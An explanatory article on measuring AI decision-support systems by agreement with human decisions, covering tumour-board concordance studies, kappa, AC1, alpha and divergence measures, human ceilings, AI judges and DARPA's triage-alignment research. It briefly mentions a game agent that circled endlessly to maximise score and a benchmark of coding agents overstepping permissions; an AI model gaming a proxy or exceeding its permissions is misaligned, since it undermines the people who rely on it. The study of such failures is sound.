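# Human decision agreement as a measure of AI alignment in decision support

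## What does it mean to judge an AI by its agreement with human decisions?

Decision support software recommends a decision to a person or makes one on the person's behalf. The decision might be which treatment a cancer patient should have, which casualty a medic should treat first, or whether a family doctor should refer someone to a specialist. A common way to test whether such a system decides well is to run it on cases that people have already decided and count how often its decisions match theirs. The people's choices are the reference decisions, and the share of cases in which the system matches them is the agreement rate. Medical papers call this rate concordance and often report it with kappa, a statistic that corrects for the matches expected by chance.

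Cancer medicine has produced many such comparisons. Hospitals often settle difficult treatment plans at a tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists discuss one patient at a time. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 studies covering 16,472 patients, which mostly compared software with the decisions of such boards or of individual physicians. Twenty-three of the studies tested Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that sorts treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". The review counted a match if the clinicians' treatment fell into either of the first two categories. In the studies whose results could be pooled, the software agreed with the clinicians in about 73% of cases, for both early and late cancers. Rates varied widely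 between individual studies, from 49% to 91% for colorectal cancer. Although the review's title refers to accuracy, it measures agreement with clinicians, which differs from accuracy whenever the clinicians are wrong.

More recent work tests large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, gave four of them 107 cases from a South Korean hospital's board for cancers of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas. Each model read a summary of each case without the board's conclusion and chose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. The models' first answers matched the board's in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases, depending on the model. Jo and colleagues call this "moderate alignment".

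In AI research, "alignment" usually means more than agreement with human decisions. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that the word names a relation, so anyone who uses it should say what has to match what. Researchers differ on this. Some mean that a system reliably does the task its developers intended, some that it does not worsen harmful social trends, and some that a future, far more capable system does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. Jha and colleagues also ask researchers to distinguish the ideal from the "alignment proxies" they measure in experiments.

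In decision support, a system can be called aligned when it serves the aims of the people it acts for. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) describes alignment as a problem between a principal, who delegates, and an agent, who acts. The task is to give the agent goals that lead to outcomes the principal wants. This can go wrong at the first step, when the principal has to work out what her own goals are.

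Past decisions are limited evidence about those goals. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that an AI could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. A record of decisions bears most directly on revealed preferences, meaning what someone's behaviour suggests they want. Gabriel thinks that satisfying these is at best a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy, since people choose badly for many reasons, including ignorance and addiction. A further limitation in medicine is that clinicians make the recorded decisions, while the interests at stake are mostly the patients'.

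A record of decisions also leaves out the reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who could take a promotion or keep more time for the children. One AI adviser recommends keeping the family time because being present matters. Another recommends the same thing because it leaves the parent free for a bigger job offer later. To someone who cares most about family, both advisers recommend the right decision, but only the first has the right reason. In the study, 121 people went through eight such dilemmas and picked an adviser to ask. The most common choice, at 40%, was an adviser that reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of the participant's own decision. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because a questionnaire about values determined which decision counted as the participant's "own". Still,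 it suggests that people want more from advice than a matching decision.

Three more terms will come up constantly.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each decision in each case. "Refer every patient with this symptom" is a policy in which all the probabilities are 0 or 1. A clinic whose doctors would refer a certain type of patient 70% of the time also has a policy, although nobody wrote it down. The human policy describes what people do.

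Utility is a number that measures how good a decision's result is by the standard the system ought to serve. In a clinic, it might combine years of healthy life with the cost and discomfort of tests.

Agreement with human decisions is a proxy for utility, meaning a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the one that matters. Gabriel gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which the score was a proxy for racing well. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, and it went round in circles indefinitely, scoring highly without finishing the race. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it or use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued this of monetary policy in 1975.

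### Yardstick, penalty and model to copy

Human decisions can play three roles in the development and use of an AI system, and arguments about agreement often go wrong because people have different roles in mind.

Human decisions used as a yardstick serve only to evaluate an AI system. Someone runs the finished system on old cases and compares its answers with what people decided. This does not change the system unless its developers act on the score. The tumour-board studies all use human decisions this way.

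An AI's decisions can be compared with what people would decide under good conditions instead of what they actually decided. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) includes a survey that asks people to rank AI systems for allocating kidneys when human staff are short. It tells them to assume that all the systems are equally accurate, and defines accuracy as a match with the decisions the respondent would make, given enough time and information. This is a better standard than a log of what staff did under pressure, but it is much harder to obtain because no archive contains those hypothetical decisions.

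An AI's decisions can also be compared with written guidelines instead of human decisions. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* checked both a language model and a tumour board against German medical guidelines in 30 cases. Both followed the guidelines completely in 17. The model was more likely to deviate where the board did, so a system can resemble a board partly because both deviate from the guidelines in the same cases. Neither comparison can show whether those deviations reflect good judgement or shared error.

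As a penalty, human decisions become part of what the system optimises. The designer starts from an estimate of utility and subtracts something for each departure from the human choice:

score(d) = U(d) − λ · D(d, h)

Here d is the decision being considered, U(d) is its estimated utility, and h is the human decision. In the simplest version, D is 1 if d and h differ and 0 if they are the same. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for differing from the human decision. Suppose a clinician has decided against a referral, and the system estimates that referring would be better by 0.3 units of utility. If λ is 0.2, the system still refers, because the gain is larger than the penalty. If λ is 0.5, it follows the clinician's decision. When λ is zero the human decision has no influence, and when λ is high enough the system always copies it. Designers usually add such a term because they distrust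 U. If the utility estimate is badly wrong in some case, staying close to what people do may limit the damage.

The third way is imitation, where the model learns from the human decision itself. In the simplest case, a developer trains a model to predict what the clinician would do and uses that prediction as the decision, without specifying a utility. Gabriel describes more ambitious methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour and then pursue those goals. Such a system could in principle do better than the people it learned from, because people can have good aims and carry them out poorly. But many different goals would make the same behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone does not show which of them the person had. To rule some out, the designer has to assume something about how rational people are, and any such assumption is open to dispute.

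Gabriel also has a more basic objection: people could be mistaken in any given case, so what they do does not settle what they ought to do. He concludes that learning from people's existing choices cannot be enough to make an AI ethical. Someone still has to decide whose choices to learn from and whether those choices were good. Imitation may still be a sensible way to build a system for a task that people do well, provided somebody has checked that they do it well.

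The uses can also overlap. A team might train a model to imitate the decisions in half of a clinic's records and then measure its agreement with the decisions in the other half. A high score would show that the imitation worked, but not whether the clinicians were right.

### Why people measure agreement

Much of the appeal of measuring agreement is practical, because the records of human decisions already exist. All but three of the analyses that Oehring and colleagues collected looked back at past cases. Jo and colleagues screened the 113 cases that their board had discussed over one year and kept 107. They did not have to recruit patients, and no patient's treatment depended on the software's recommendations. Past cases are therefore the obvious place to start with an untested system.

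Agreement can also be measured before the outcome is known. To find out whether surgery or chemotherapy was the better first step for a patient with pancreatic cancer, a researcher may have to wait months or years, and will then see only the result of the treatment the patient had. The researcher can compare the AI's recommendation with the board's the same afternoon. Jo and colleagues state plainly that they report no patient outcomes. In some fields there may be no agreed right answer to wait for. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) gives this as the reason for proposing to score military decision systems by their alignment with trusted humans.

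Experts are also unlikely to reject the standard, because those whose cooperation a system needs often made the reference decisions themselves or are similar to the people who did. Jo and colleagues note that tumour boards are widely regarded as the current standard for complex cancer decisions. They add that a board's decision is not necessarily the single correct answer, and that a mismatch may reflect local practice or facts about the patient that the written summary left out. Similarly, a model that agrees with a board may have reasoned well about the patient, or it may just have matched local practice.

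Measuring an AI by its agreement with people's original decisions gives it no credit for helping them revise those decisions. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a small trial, a board discussed 17 patients as usual and reached its decisions before seeing the recommendations of two language models. It could then revise its decisions if that seemed beneficial. The board revised one decision because a model's recommendation had drawn its attention to a follow-up examination that had not yet taken place. One patient in 17 is weak evidence for how often this happens (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 29%), but hospitals presumably want this kind of help from decision support.

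### A clinic with 1,000 referral decisions

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients and must decide whether to refer each one to a specialist. Of these patients, 100 need a referral and 900 do not. A real clinic would not know which are which at the time, but in this invented example we do, so we can compare agreement with results exactly.

The clinicians refer 100 patients, of whom 70 need a referral and 30 do not. They fail to refer another 30 patients who need one. They therefore make 60 errors and are right about the other 940 patients. For simplicity, this example treats both kinds of error as equally bad, though in practice a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary appointment.

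Suppose the clinic is considering four systems. System A copies the clinicians in every case. System B never refers anyone. System C is always right, so it disagrees with the clinicians only in the 60 cases where they were wrong. System D makes all 60 of the clinicians' errors and disagrees with them only where they were right. It sends home 30 of the 70 patients they correctly referred and refers 30 of the 870 they correctly sent home.

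| Who decides | Patients referred | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Total errors | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100 | 30 | 30 | 60 | (reference) |
| System A: copies the clinicians | 100 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 100% |
| System B: never refers | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| System C: always right | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| System D: departs only where the clinicians were right | 100 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 94% |

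System A ranks first by agreement, C and D tie for second, and B is last. The order by errors, from fewest to most, is C, A, B, D. A manager who saw only the right-hand column could not tell C, which makes no mistakes, from D, which makes 120.

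## How is agreement calculated, and how high can it go?

The agreement rate needs only one division. System C matches the clinicians in 940 of the clinic's 1,000 cases, so its rate is 94%.

Agreement rates also depend on what researchers count as a match. The Watson for Oncology review counted treatments that the software listed only "for consideration", and a stricter rule could only have lowered the rates. The rates are also less certain when there are few cases. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) asks researchers to report confidence intervals because a figure alone looks more precise than it is. The South Korean tumour-board study had 107 cases, so the best model's 72.9% agreement rate is uncertain by roughly eight percentage points either way.

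A bigger problem is that two parties can agree often without having much in common, as System B's 90% shows.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the agreement rate with the rate that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement rate. P_e is the agreement rate expected if the two parties decided independently but made each decision as often as they do now. The clinicians and System C both refer 10% of patients. If their decisions were unrelated, both would refer the same patient in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1) and both would send the same patient home in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). P_e is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67.

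Systems A and D also refer 10% of patients, so they have the same P_e of 0.82. A's kappa is 1 and D's is 0.67. For System B, which never refers, P_e is 0.90. That equals its actual agreement rate, so its kappa is 0. This is the right value, because B's decisions carry no information about which patients the clinicians would refer.

But kappa gives C and D the same score, just as the agreement rate did. Cross-tabulating each system's decisions with the clinicians' shows why:

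| | System refers | System does not refer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians refer | 70 | 30 |
| Clinicians do not refer | 30 | 870 |

This table is identical for C and D, so any statistic that uses only its four counts must give both systems the same score. To tell them apart, someone has to find out which patients needed a referral. Knowing how accurate the clinicians are helps only a little. If they are right in 94% of cases, a system that agrees with them 94% of the time could be right in anywhere from 88% of cases (D) to 100% (C).

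### The prevalence problem

High agreement is easy to reach when a decision is rare. If clinicians refer 1% of patients, a system that never refers anyone agrees with them 99% of the time. Kappa corrects for this, but kappa scores are hard to compare between clinics with different referral rates. Suppose a system agrees with the clinicians in 94% of 1,000 cases. If the system and the clinicians each refer half of the patients, kappa is 0.88. If each refers 10%, kappa is 0.67. If each refers 3%, they have no referred patients in common, and kappa is −0.03.

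Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the prevalence paradox. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, encountered it when comparing an AI judge, Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash, with human annotators. The judge's kappa was 0.85 for violations involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that agents rarely committed. The paper attributes most of the near-zero scores to rarity. That is plausible, but a judge that missed the rare violations would get the same score. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures. Publishing the four counts would be better still, since readers could then see how many rare cases there were and how the judge and annotators labelled them.

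Some researchers use a different chance correction, Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when one decision dominates. For two options, its chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two parties' referral rates. System C scores 0.93 on AC1, but System B scores 0.89, so a system that never refers looks nearly as good as one that is always right. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) compared such statistics on simulated annotators who made random errors. As one label became very common or very rare, a kappa-type measure fell and AC1 rose.

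This makes verbal labels for agreement unreliable. Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale calls a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", a label that fits both the best and the worst system in the clinic. James notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted.

### Ordered decisions and several raters

Kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. That is inappropriate when decisions have an order, such as no referral, routine referral and urgent referral. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

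κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij · O_ij) / (Σ w_ij · E_ij)

O_ij is the share of cases in which one party chooses option i and the other chooses j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that disagreement. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two options. On a three-point scale, the penalty is 0.25 for a disagreement of one step and 1 for a disagreement of two.

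Suppose clinicians grade 100 patients and choose no referral for 60, a routine referral for 30 and an urgent referral for 10. Two systems each disagree with the clinicians about ten patients. The first grades five of the routine patients as urgent and five of the urgent patients as routine. The second grades five of the urgent patients as needing no referral and five of the no-referral patients as urgent. Ordinary kappa is 0.81 for both systems. Quadratic weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, is 0.89 for the first and 0.56 for the second. But choosing the weights means judging how harmful each error is, and the standard weights are symmetric, so they treat sending an urgent patient home as no worse than urgently referring a patient who needs no referral.

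Krippendorff's alpha extends the comparison to any number of raters, and it still works when some raters have not seen every case:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between raters on the same case. D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. Researchers can choose how to measure disagreement, so alpha also works for ordered decisions. With two raters and two options, alpha is usually close to kappa. System C scores 0.67 on both. System B's alpha is −0.05, which differs from its kappa because alpha pools the two parties' decisions to calculate chance agreement, whereas kappa keeps their frequencies separate. Alpha is particularly useful for measuring how much a clinic's doctors agree with each other before comparing any system with them.

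### Comparing distributions when people differ

Kappa and the agreement rate both compare the system with one human answer per case, but different doctors may decide the same case differently. For patients whom the clinic's doctors would refer 70% of the time, a system that always refers agrees with a randomly chosen doctor 70% of the time. A system that refers a random 70% of these patients matches the doctors' referral rate but agrees with a randomly chosen doctor only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So the agreement rate favours a system that is more consistent than the doctors it is supposed to resemble.

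Researchers who want to compare whole policies often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(d) · log(P(d) / Q(d))

P(d) and Q(d) are the probabilities of decision d under the two policies, and the sum runs over all possible decisions. The result is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Let P be the doctors' policy (70% referral) and Q the policy of a system that refers 90% of these patients. With natural logarithms, D_KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.15 and D_KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.12. For the system that always refers, the divergence is infinite with the doctors' policy first, because the doctors sometimes make a choice to which the system gives zero probability. With the system's policy first, it is 0.36. The human policy should go first if the main concern is systems ruling out options that people use, and the system's policy should go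 first if the main concern is systems doing things that people never do.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both the asymmetry and the infinities. It is the mean of each policy's KL divergence from the average of the two policies. For the doctors and the system that always refers, it is 0.12.

All these calculations need an estimate of the human probabilities, which a record with one doctor's decision per patient does not supply directly. Either several doctors have to decide the same cases, or someone has to model how doctors decide similar ones.

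### Comparing errors instead of decisions

If the right answers are known, a researcher can ask whether a system makes the same mistakes as people. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies the kappa formula to being right or wrong:

EC = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp), where p_exp = p_A · p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

Here p_obs is the share of cases in which both parties are right or both are wrong, and p_A and p_B are their accuracies. The clinicians' accuracy is 0.94 and System D's is 0.88, so p_exp is 0.834. Since p_obs is 0.94, System D's error consistency with the clinicians is 0.64. System C makes no errors, so it shares none with the clinicians and its error consistency is 0.

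| System | Agreement rate | Kappa | AC1 | Error consistency | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copies the clinicians | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60 |
| B: never refers | 90% | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 100 |
| C: always right | 94% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0 |
| D: departs only where the clinicians were right | 94% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 120 |

Error consistency does separate C from D, but it scores D much higher. It measures whether a system makes mistakes on the same cases as people, and a clinic may well prefer a system that doesn't. D repeats all 60 of the clinicians' mistakes, so a clinician who checks its decisions is unlikely to notice those mistakes.

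Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, take a more favourable view of human-like errors, and argue that models better aligned with humans are inherently more trustworthy. They criticise error consistency for ignoring which mistake each party made. For example, two systems may both misclassify a picture of a bear, one as a cat and the other as a book. The paper's first new measure, misclassification agreement, is kappa calculated on the wrong answers in cases where both parties erred. It needs at least three options. In the clinic, there is only one wrong answer for each patient, so two parties who are both wrong always agree.

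Their second measure, class-level error similarity, does not need case-by-case records. For each true category i, it takes the distribution of wrong answers given by each party, π_i, and compares the two:

CLES = 1 / (1 + Σ w_i · JSD(π_i^A, π_i^B))

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and w_i is the number of errors the two parties made in that category. A researcher can therefore compare a new system with an old study that published only summary tables. Because the weights are counts rather than proportions, a larger test set with the same pattern of errors gives a lower score. This means scores are comparable only on the same data.

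Xu and colleagues tried these measures on distorted photographs that both people and image-recognition models had labelled, and on three harder image and video datasets. Pairs of models made the most similar errors, followed by pairs of people, then pairs of one person and one model. The measures often gave different results. On badly corrupted images, some pairs failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers, which produced high error consistency and low misclassification agreement.

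Within a dataset, models that made more similar errors also tended to have more similar internal representations. This is some evidence that similar mistakes reflect similar processing, but it comes only from comparisons between models. Xu and colleagues warn that the error measures may be unreliable for almost perfect systems, because they make few errors to compare. The larger obstacle for decision support is that someone must already know the right answers to identify the errors.

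### The Alignment Compliance Index

Language models add another complication, because the same model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proposed an index that combines agreement with a clinician and agreement between a model's own runs. It measures how both change after an attempt to align the model:

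ACI = (C_after − C_before) + w · (P_after − P_before)

C is the model's average kappa with the clinician, P is the average kappa between repeated runs, and w is a weight that Kohane set to 1.

For each of 200 pairs of simulated patients, one clinician, Kohane himself, chose which patient a primary-care doctor should see first. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all leading models in mid-2024, then decided the same pairs three times each. Their average kappas with Kohane were 0.17, 0.23 and 0.17, respectively. After the models had seen 100 other pairs with expert decisions, GPT-4o's kappa rose to 0.26, while Gemini's fell to 0.14 and Claude's to 0.05.

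A model's index can be high even when its agreement with the clinician falls. In another test, Kohane told the models to decide by how many quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life, each patient stood to gain. GPT-4o's kappa with the clinician fell from 0.17 to 0.09. But its three runs now agreed perfectly with one another, up from a kappa of −0.14, so its index was 1.07, the highest in the study. In a simpler task, Claude matched the clinician perfectly both before and after it saw examples, and its index was 0 because it had nothing to improve. The index describes how a model responds to instruction, and readers need the separate values of C and P to know whether the response was good.

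Agreement also depended heavily on the standard. When Kohane changed the standard to put every patient with eye pain first, Claude's kappa on that simpler task dropped from 1.00 to 0.31. With only one clinician, we can't tell whether 0.17 is low for these 200 pairs, because a second clinician might have scored either 0.8 or 0.3 against Kohane.

### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the level at which people agree with each other, or with themselves when they judge the same case again. These two levels can differ widely, as repeated surveys about kidney transplants show.

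In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs of patients, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time for pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for three controversial pairs.

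Given these figures, even a system that had learned each participant's usual choice perfectly would match only about 86% to 88% of their answers on the controversial pairs. Participants' answers split 63 to 37, 53 to 47 and 72 to 28 on these pairs, so a system that gave everyone the same answer would match at most 53% to 72%, depending on the pair, by choosing the more popular patient.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar instability among 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair of patients, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. When Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each person's choices, one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of participants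 than for the most stable group. Someone who saw only the agreement rates might have blamed the model for the difference.

A changed answer can reflect a change of mind rather than noise. In interviews about the same kind of decision, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that some people changed their minds while explaining themselves, including two who revised their view on whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. If people improve their judgement in this way, their later answers are a better standard than their earlier ones, and averaging the two would be a mistake. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

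These participants were not doctors, and no real patient depended on their answers. Professionals might or might not be more consistent. *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that researchers in fields such as physiotherapy and speech pathology often report how well raters agree with themselves, while those who build language datasets very rarely do. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) shows that this can be checked with little extra work, by giving raters five of their questions twice. A hospital would learn much more about its reference decisions by repeating a few cases than by calculating the agreement rate more precisely.

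### Reading a score against the ceiling

A system can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so human agreement is not the upper limit it is often taken to be. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) argues this from simulations, and simple arithmetic gives the same result. If three doctors each choose correctly between two options 80% of the time and make their errors independently, any two of them agree in 68% of cases, because both are right in 64% and both are wrong in 4%. A system that is always right agrees with each doctor 80% of the time, and with the majority of the three about 90% of the time. Agreement between two doctors is lower because either of them can make an error, whereas only the doctor can when a doctor is compared with the system.

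The result depends on the doctors' errors being independent. If the doctors share a mistaken habit, they agree with each other more and with the correct system less. High human agreement therefore shows that a standard is consistent, but not that it is correct. James makes the same distinction and adds that tight deadlines can inflate agreement by pushing people towards superficial judgements.

Agreement between humans can be compared fairly with a system's agreement with humans only if both are calculated on the same cases, with the same statistic and against the same kind of reference. Scoring the system against a panel's majority but humans against other individuals is misleading, because majorities are less noisy. A better test is to compare each doctor with the majority of the others, and the system with those same majorities.

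A system that matches the human level agrees with the doctors about as much as they agree with each other. If two clinicians in the referral clinic agreed with a kappa of 0.67, Systems C and D would both match the human level exactly.

### AI judges and raters who disagree

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns AI judges, which are language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. Developers usually validate a judge by its agreement with human raters, so they must also decide what to do when the raters disagree.

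*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) had four people label 168 images. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts assess, among other things, whether a model had merely memorised a scientific law. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked six annotators whether a model's responses broke particular rules.

| Study | People with each other | AI judge with people |
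|---|---|---|
| *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (weighted kappa) | 0.53 on average | 0.53 to 0.58 with individuals, 0.73 with the majority |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (kappa, memorisation) | 0.62 to 0.88 | 0.77 with the experts' combined labels |
| *EUDAIMONIA* (kappa) | 0.76 | 0.71 with individuals |

In all three, the judge is roughly as close to people as people are to each other. Most of the jump from the individual scores to the 0.73 in the first row probably comes from using a majority as the reference, rather than from the judge outperforming people. The judge's lead is much smaller in a fairer comparison from the same study. Its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of the four people, while each person's had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three.

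The choice of human reference can affect measured agreement more than the choice of AI judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 between AI judges and human experts across ten studies. But in one study it covers, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority only 51% of the time. An overall kappa can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

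AI judges also tend to agree with each other. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, alpha was 0.82 among three AI judges and 0.69 among three people. This may be because the AI judges apply the rules more carefully or because they share the same biases.

A more basic objection is that many cases have no single right rating. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, points out that treating differences between raters as noise assumes there is one true answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, identify three reasons why ratings vary. Raters may interpret a case differently, make a mistake, or find two answers reasonable and have to pick one. In the last situation, two raters with identical views can appear to disagree.

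Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual method involves combining the human ratings into one correct label per comment and picking the judge that matches those labels most often. The judge chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one the researchers chose after allowing for several reasonable ratings. They suggest asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Doctors at the referral clinic could do the same, and the clinic could then tell a system that chose another acceptable option from one that made a decision no doctor there would defend.

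## Does agreement predict whether people will trust a system?

In the referral clinic, every patient either needs a specialist or does not, so agreement is only a proxy for being right. Other decisions have no right answer. When a gunman fired on a concert crowd in Las Vegas in 2017, one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds, and a small team had to choose whom to treat first. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate decisions with little guidance and perhaps no good option. Two experienced surgeons could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether to spend an hour on one dying patient or on four with lesser wounds.

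Suppose one of those surgeons has to delegate such decisions. She cannot use accuracy to pick a delegate, because neither option in these decisions is an error. She may reasonably want a delegate who would choose as she would, and she can use a measure of agreement to see how close each candidate comes. This is the strongest case for measuring agreement. Expert disagreement limits how well one system can match everybody, so in this case it is also a reason to match one expert at a time.

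DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment in 2022 to test this idea. It aims at systems that could make triage decisions without human supervision. In DARPA's original plan, triage professionals would read a set of decisions without knowing whether they came from an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm or a human colleague. They would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

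### From a medic's choices to an alignment score

Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the decision systems, CACI International evaluates them, and other teams work out how to measure differences between decision-makers (DARPA, 2023).

The programme calls these differences attributes, meaning lasting tendencies that show when the medical facts leave a choice open. McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested four attributes, none of which measures medical skill, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Merit focus is how much someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation. Affiliation focus is how much someone prioritises patients with closer ties to their own military unit. The other two are how much weight a medic gives to personal safety and whether the medic would rather search for more casualties or stay with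 the current ones.

Researchers measure an attribute by giving a person short scenarios that force a choice. For example, the person might have to choose between helping several moderately injured patients and helping one severely injured patient, to measure how much they care about the number of lives saved. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) combined such scenarios with psychological questionnaires. They describe each attribute with a probability distribution because even someone with stable values chooses differently as circumstances change. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 scenario questions per person. They asked fewer and used a statistical method to smooth the answers into a distribution, so the profiles are approximate.

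McVay and colleagues tested whether such profiles predict behaviour in a more realistic setting, a virtual-reality emergency. The written assessment predicted, among other things, the order in which participants treated casualties. The paper gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how accurate these predictions were.

The next step is to set a system to match the profile, and the last is to score the match. Cohn and colleagues score it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where a lower score means a closer match. As a simplified example, suppose a medic puts the blameless patient first in 80% of a set of dilemmas. A system that does so in 90% of them has a divergence of 0.01 from her, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.19. A system that does so in 80% would score zero even if it did so in different dilemmas, and it could disagree with her in as many as 40% of them. Smith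 and colleagues used a cruder score that avoids this problem, giving a decision-maker 1 for making the same choice as the participant and 0 for the opposite one.

### The thief and the person who tried to stop him

Matching a language model to an attribute can be as simple as writing the attribute into its instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes software for comparing models with and without such instructions. In one of its cases, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are more serious, and the model must decide whom to treat first.

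The baseline version, which was instructed to reason step by step from medical knowledge, chose the thief because of the severity of the injuries. The researchers then set the same small model, Mistral 7B, to high "moral desert", an attribute close to merit focus. The new instructions told it to favour patients with moral merit, such as people hurt while helping others, and allowed it to hold back resources from people hurt while doing wrong. It now chose the person who had tried to stop the thief and gave that person's greater "moral merit" as its reason.

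The model had received no new information about either patient. If the researchers had set it to low moral desert, treating the thief first would have matched the target. This standard is very different from the one in the clinic, because whether a decision is aligned now depends on the medic.

Ravichandran and colleagues measured how often models chose the option that matched a target setting, high or low, for each of six attributes. A model that gave the same answer for both settings would be right half the time. Four models averaged 49% to 50% without attribute instructions and 66% to 75% with them, so the method works, but far from perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that they did not connect these scores to any practical outcome, such as clinical usefulness.

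### What the trust experiments found

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 service members, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. After each participant completed the attribute assessment, the researchers found the settings closest to and furthest from that person's profile. They then showed the participant decisions from an aligned system, a misaligned one and a baseline, and asked how much they trusted each.

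Trust correlated with alignment, at 0.22 when the systems matched people on a single attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several. In a separate test, participants had to choose either the aligned system or the baseline as their delegate, and "delegators" chose the aligned system 85% of the time.

Smith and colleagues ran a pilot for the same programme with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Participants worked through four triage scenarios, then saw what a fictional decision-maker had done in similar ones, with details such as the injury and the patient's sex changed to hide the resemblance. Participants again placed more trust in a decision-maker who had chosen as they did.

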